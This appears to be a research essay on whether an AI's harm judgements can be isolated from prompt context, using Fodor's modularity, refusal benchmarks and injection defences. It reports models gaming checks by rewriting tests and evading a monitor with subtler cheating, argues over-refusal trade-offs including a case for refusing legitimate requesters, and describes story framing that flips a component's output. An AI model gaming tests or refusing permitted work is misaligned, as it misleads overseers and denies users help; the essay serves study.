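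An active module has no such protection, because in the formula every active module receives the same h_in, which attention has already mixed with information from the rest of the prompt. Suppose a developer used routing to train a module only on examples of harm, and the module subtracts its second input from its first. A plain request gives it the input (4, 1), so it outputs 3. Putting a story around the request changes the input to (4, 6), so it outputs −2. The story changes the sign of the output even though the module never trained on stories and its weights stay the same. In Fodor's terms, routing controls what goes into a module's proprietary database, while encapsulation requires control over what the module can consult as it works. A developer who wanted both would have to combine routing with a mask.

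### Actions, refusals and values

CaMeL and FIDES offer the strongest protection, but only for an agent's actions. Their policies can guarantee that a web page will not cause an agent to send money. ASIDE and the attention gates also protect mainly against instructions in data, but without a guarantee. All four rely on trusted and untrusted text arriving from different places, so that ordinary software can label them correctly.

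Refusals rarely have this advantage, because a harmful request and the argument for granting it usually come from the same user. FIDES treats the user as trusted, and the attention gates treat everything the user writes alike. Segment embeddings can at least separate a developer's safety instructions from the user's attempts to override them. Wu and colleagues also tested their method on jailbreak prompts, which were not in their training data, and found that robustness, averaged across all the kinds of attack they tried, improved by up to 19 points. But the request and the argument still get the same segment embedding, and a component would have to read both to separate them.

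Other designs reduce the need for the model to refuse. A separate classifier that reads only the reply can block it regardless of what the user argued, and a model without a virology module contains less information that would be dangerous to disclose.

The nearest example for value judgements is a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. Models trained by reinforcement learning often do this. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model two sets of extra neurons, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor detected reward hacking, only the set to discard could learn from that attempt. The researchers removed that set after training.

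The researchers tested routing on Qwen3 8B with arithmetic puzzles, where the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor could detect only the crudest kind of cheating. When the researchers only penalised the cheating it detected, the model learned a subtler kind and used it on about 26% of puzzles. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before training. The researchers also used a version of the method to train a 32-billion-parameter model on examples that contained cheating. That model never cheated when given prompts designed to make it do so.

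The last result is encouraging because the pressure to cheat came from the prompt. But the method removes a tendency to cheat without creating a protected judgement that cheating is wrong, and the remaining model can still read any argument in its prompt. None of these studies trained part of a model to judge right and wrong and then restricted what that part could read.

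## Whether harm can be judged without context

A developer who wanted to encapsulate a model's judgments of harm would have to decide what information those judgments can draw on. Fodor's argument that central systems are not modular suggests that any restriction would make the judgments worse, because nobody can say in advance which facts will be relevant.

### Fodor's argument and its parallel for harm

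Fodor's argument concerns how people form, or "fix", beliefs. The left column follows the steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the right column adapts them to harm:

| Fixing beliefs | Judging harm |
|---|---|
| Central systems fix beliefs. | A system that refuses harmful requests has to judge whether answering would do harm. |
| Fixing beliefs is isotropic and Quinean. | Judging harm is isotropic and Quinean. |
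| Encapsulated systems cannot carry out isotropic and Quinean processes. | The same premise applies. |
| So no encapsulated system can fix beliefs. | So no encapsulated system can judge harm. |
| Modules are encapsulated, so central systems are not modules. | No further step is needed. |

A process is isotropic if anything the person knows could be relevant to it. Fodor took science as his model, where "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if its result depends on all of the person's beliefs taken together. For example, scientists prefer theories that are simple and disturb little of what they already accept, and they can't assess either quality by checking a few facts one at a time.

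Suppose a school's chatbot can read the school's files, and someone writes "Send me the answers to Friday's chemistry test." The chatbot should help the teacher who will mark the test, but not a pupil who has yet to sit it. After the test, the pupil can have the answers. But if snow closes the school on Friday and the test moves to Monday, a pupil who asks on Saturday still shouldn't get them. So the chatbot may need even a weather report to judge whether sending the answers would do harm.

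The judgement can also be Quinean. Suppose the sender claims to be the teacher, but the message came at midnight, from a new account, after a question about chemistry homework. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but together they make the claim look doubtful.

A judge that reads only the request has to treat every sender alike. Let p be the share of senders who should not have the answers. Refusing everyone is the better policy if

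$$p \times C_{\text{leak}} > (1 - p) \times C_{\text{refusal}}$$

where the C's are the costs of giving the answers to the wrong person and of refusing the right one. Suppose that pupils send one request in ten, and that a leak is 20 times as costly as a mistaken refusal. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.9, so the judge should refuse everyone, including the nine in ten who are entitled to the answers. These mistaken refusals are the price of not knowing who is asking.

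The argument is weaker against language models than it was against Fodor's modules, which held small, specialised databases. A separate language model that reads only the request still has general knowledge in its weights, including botany and astronomy. But it lacks information about the particular situation, such as who is asking, and about anything that happened after its training.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. A fact can be relevant in principle but almost never matter in practice. For example, a weather report is unlikely to change whether a chatbot should give out a bread recipe. The premises show that an encapsulated judge will sometimes be wrong. Whether it is good enough depends on how often context changes the right answer and how serious the errors are.

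### Irrelevant wording, false claims and all context

Developers who want refusals to withstand context may want any of three things:

| What the judge should ignore | Result in the school example | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant wording | A pupil gets the same refusal after asking for the answers as a poem | Recognising what has no bearing on harm |
| False claims | The chatbot helps the teacher but not a pupil posing as the teacher | Checking claims against other evidence |
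| All context | The teacher and the pupil get the same reply | Reading only the request |

Ignoring wording that has no bearing on harm doesn't make a judgement of harm less accurate. Many of the failures that researchers have traced inside models involve such wording, including the loss of refusal when a prompt demands a single-letter answer.

A judge that ignores false claims but not true ones needs more information, which is nearly the opposite of encapsulation. The teacher and the pupil can both type "I am the teacher", so the judge has to look elsewhere, for instance at the school's login records. Suppose that, in the example, 90 of 100 requests come from teachers who say who they are, and the other ten come from pupils, five of whom pretend to be teachers. About 5% of the claims are then false, and refusing everyone who makes the claim is still slightly better if each kind of mistake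 is as bad as before. A login that pupils can't fake would let the chatbot help the teachers safely.

A judge that ignores all context can't fall for a lie about who is asking, but it can't use the login records either.

### Hazards that a detector can recognise from content

Context matters much less for some requests. Hardly anyone who asks a public chatbot for complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands has a legitimate need for them, and one wrong answer could be disastrous, so refusal is the better policy whatever the sender says. A detector for such requests would only have to detect whether a text asks for or contains instructions of this kind, which is a narrower task than judging harm in general. It would resemble a module in Fodor's sense because its subject matter is restricted and its output is shallow, a yes or a no.

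According to this reply, a model can refuse harmful requests without judging whether each answer would do harm, contrary to the parallel argument's first premise. Classifiers that read only a model's output already work roughly this way, although some outputs make sense only alongside the prompt.

In biology, dangerous and legitimate requests can be hard to separate by content. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set have the same framing but different targets: a benign human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers assigned these risk levels by fixed rules, such as whether the organism is on a US government list of dangerous agents, and a simple detector could apply the same rules without context. But a task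 with a listed target isn't necessarily harmful, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards a treatment.

On the same prompts, refusal rates for the 19 models in the study ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the prompts were benign, so the model with the highest rate must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the risk levels apart but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

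Weidener and colleagues also tried different system prompts on a sample of 36 tasks. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. The stability of the Claude refusals may not come from an encapsulated judgment of harm inside the models, because 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models in the main test carried the same reason code, and the researchers attribute them to the way Anthropic serves its models rather than to case-by-case reasoning by the models. Claude Opus 4.7, whose refusals changed little with the system prompt, also separated the risk levels much less well than earlier versions and did not detect more of the riskiest tasks.

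### Over-refusal in general use

Outside biology, how often models refuse harmless prompts depends heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured this for six models in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

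On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the mistaken refusals came from the classifier, so improving only the model's judgement would leave most of them in place.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 32.8% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 82.2% and 7.0%. Researchers found a similar trade-off when they steered models towards refusal inside roleplays.

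These figures don't measure how much isolation alone reduces accuracy. The prompts came without any conversation, so the models had no context to ignore. Some mistakes come from misreading the request, as when a model takes "kill a Python process" for violence, and a model that understood the wording better could avoid them without knowing who was asking. To measure the effect of isolation, researchers would need to give the same model the same requests with and without true information about the sender.

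### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a narrow detector of harm, a "violence inhibition mechanism". Ethologists had observed that some animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission. Blair suggested that signs of distress, such as crying or a sad face, similarly make a person withdraw from what they are doing. As children grow up, the thought of an act that causes distress would come to trigger the mechanism too. Blair meant this to explain why people think hitting someone is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but think talking in class is wrong only if the teacher forbids it.

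Blair predicted that psychopaths, in whom the mechanism would be faulty, would not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. When he compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others, the psychopaths largely failed to make the distinction. But they treated both kinds of rule as serious, whereas the theory had suggested that they would treat both as conventions. Blair attributed this to a wish to appear reformed.

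Later work weakened the case. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave a larger group of inmates a version of the task that told them how many of the acts were moral violations, so that inmates could not do well by rating every act as serious. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates did. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that earthquake victims also show distress, but nobody concludes that the earthquake acted wrongly. Blair later made the mechanism part of a broader account of emotional learning.

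Even if people have such a mechanism, it could supply only one input to a judgement of wrongdoing. A child crying at the dentist's gives the same signal as a child someone is hurting, so an observer needs context to tell the cases apart. Detecting dangerous instructions is easier because the instructions are themselves the hazard, rather than a sign that something may be wrong.

### Letting in some context

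Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation is a compromise between reading everything and reading only the request. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) discusses it in relation to people's ability to understand one another's minds. Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny had argued that this ability can't be encapsulated, because in a detective story any remote fact may bear on whether a witness is credible. Carruthers replied that the ability could remain a separate system and query other systems for the facts it needs.

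Chandra and colleagues compare such a system to SQL, a programming language for searching databases. SQL has built-in methods for sorting and filtering but contains no information about apartments. A programmer who wants the ten cheapest two-bedroom apartments near a station has to supply the listings and a way to calculate walking distance. Similarly, a system for judging harm could have a fixed method and require a few facts as input, such as whether the sender is on the staff and whether the test has taken place.

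The weak point is the source of those facts. A SQL query will correctly return the cheapest apartments in a list even if the prices are invented. If the chatbot takes the sender's word that they are a teacher, its verdict may be wrong even though its method is unchanged. A fixed list of questions may also omit the one that matters, such as whether snow closed the school. If the judge instead chooses its questions after reading the sender's message, the message can influence which ones it asks.

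In *The Perception–Cognition Border*, Green (2023) proposes a limit on the kinds of information a perceptual process can use, rather than on the amount. On this view, thought can influence perception, but each perceptual process works with a fixed set of variables. For example, a process might calculate an object's size from its distance and the size of its image on the retina. An expectation might change the value the process uses for distance, but it can't make the process take colour into account.

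A harm check could likewise use only two variables: how dangerous the material is and whether the sender is permitted to have it. Context could change either value, but the check would have no variable for the demands of a story or the format of the answer, which would help it ignore irrelevant wording. A lie about permission could still affect the result, because permission is one of the variables.

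A developer could add a limit that Green does not propose, on how much permission can count:

$$\text{score} = \text{danger} - \min(\text{permission},\, 2)$$

Suppose the judge subtracts permission from danger and refuses when the score is above 1. If the test answers have a danger of 3, a teacher with a permission of 2 gets them because the request scores 1. A pupil with no permission is refused because the request scores 3, though a pupil who lies well enough would get them too. But if the weapon instructions have a danger of 10 and permission can't exceed 2, the score is at least 8 whatever the sender claims, so lies could affect only the less dangerous requests.

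On Green's account, thought can also influence which perceptual processes run. One drawing can look like either a rat or a man's face, and someone who sees only the rat may see the face after a hint. According to Green, the hint draws attention to the facial features, which activates a different process with its own fixed variables. Similarly, a story might lead a model to assess a request as fiction and never run its judgement of harm. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the judgement run on every request, which is another of Fodor's criteria.

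*Perception needs modular stimulus-control*, a 2023 article, objects that Green's account would wrongly imply that processes that use knowledge of grammar are perceptual. The objection matters for a theory of perception, but it doesn't count against using the restriction elsewhere. If grammatical processing has a fixed set of variables without being perception, other kinds of judgement might have one too.

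### Whether isolation is needed for speed

Fodor's modules are fast partly because they use little information, but Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, doubts that encapsulation explains the speed of perception, because perception involves much harder computational problems than accessing information. As Green reports the argument, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables a process has to combine. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, regardless of how many facts are stored. If this is right, speed may be a weaker reason to isolate a judge of harm than Fodor's account suggests.

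The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection from the philosopher Richard Samuels, that a process with access to a whole database can still finish quickly if it searches only part of it. A fast process that judges harm therefore has to be selective about what it consults, but it can still have access to the rest. So the case for isolating it has to rest mainly on resistance to manipulation.

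### How much context improves judgements of harm

Isolating a judge of harm from context would do little damage if context barely improved its judgments. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 prompts used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, around the end of the models' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%.

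The same kind of explanation gave no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the models could already interpret the regional terms. Shuffling the explanations so that each prompt came with an irrelevant one did not notably reduce performance on either set. These judges were therefore fairly robust to irrelevant text, and relevant text helped mainly when it supplied information they lacked.

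The experiment probably understates the value of context, because the explanations clarified what a request meant and never changed whether it was safe. In the school example, the request is clear and the missing information is who sent it. The researchers also supplied only true explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a false one would mislead the judges. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges would be more vulnerable to incorrect information.

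### Closed to good arguments as well as bad ones

Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, examines beliefs that encapsulation keeps from responding to reasons the person already has. Suppose you know that a friend is frowning because of a headache. When you glance at them, you may still automatically believe they are angry, because the system that detects emotions can't use what you know. Jenkin argues that such a belief is still somewhat irrational, but less so the more encapsulated the system that produced it.

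The same barrier would keep true explanations from correcting an encapsulated harm check. The chemistry teacher could prove who they were and still get a refusal. The check can't admit only the good arguments, because it would have to assess the arguments to tell which ones are good.

Jenkin points out that encapsulated systems can still learn slowly. Chess masters learn to see available moves at a glance because years of play have built their knowledge of the rules into their vision. The equivalent for a language model is retraining. A developer who discovers that a judge keeps refusing legitimate requests can retrain it without letting arguments in the prompt influence its decisions, but the retraining would come too late for the teacher who needs the answers today.

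Existing AI judges show something like Jenkin's failures when a developer changes the rules. Alloula and colleagues gave their judges altered safety policies, such as one that counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, though the new policies required changing more than 15%. The judges were more than twice as responsive when the researchers presented the same rules as a way to sort prompts into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. So they could apply the rules, but often didn't when asked to judge safety.
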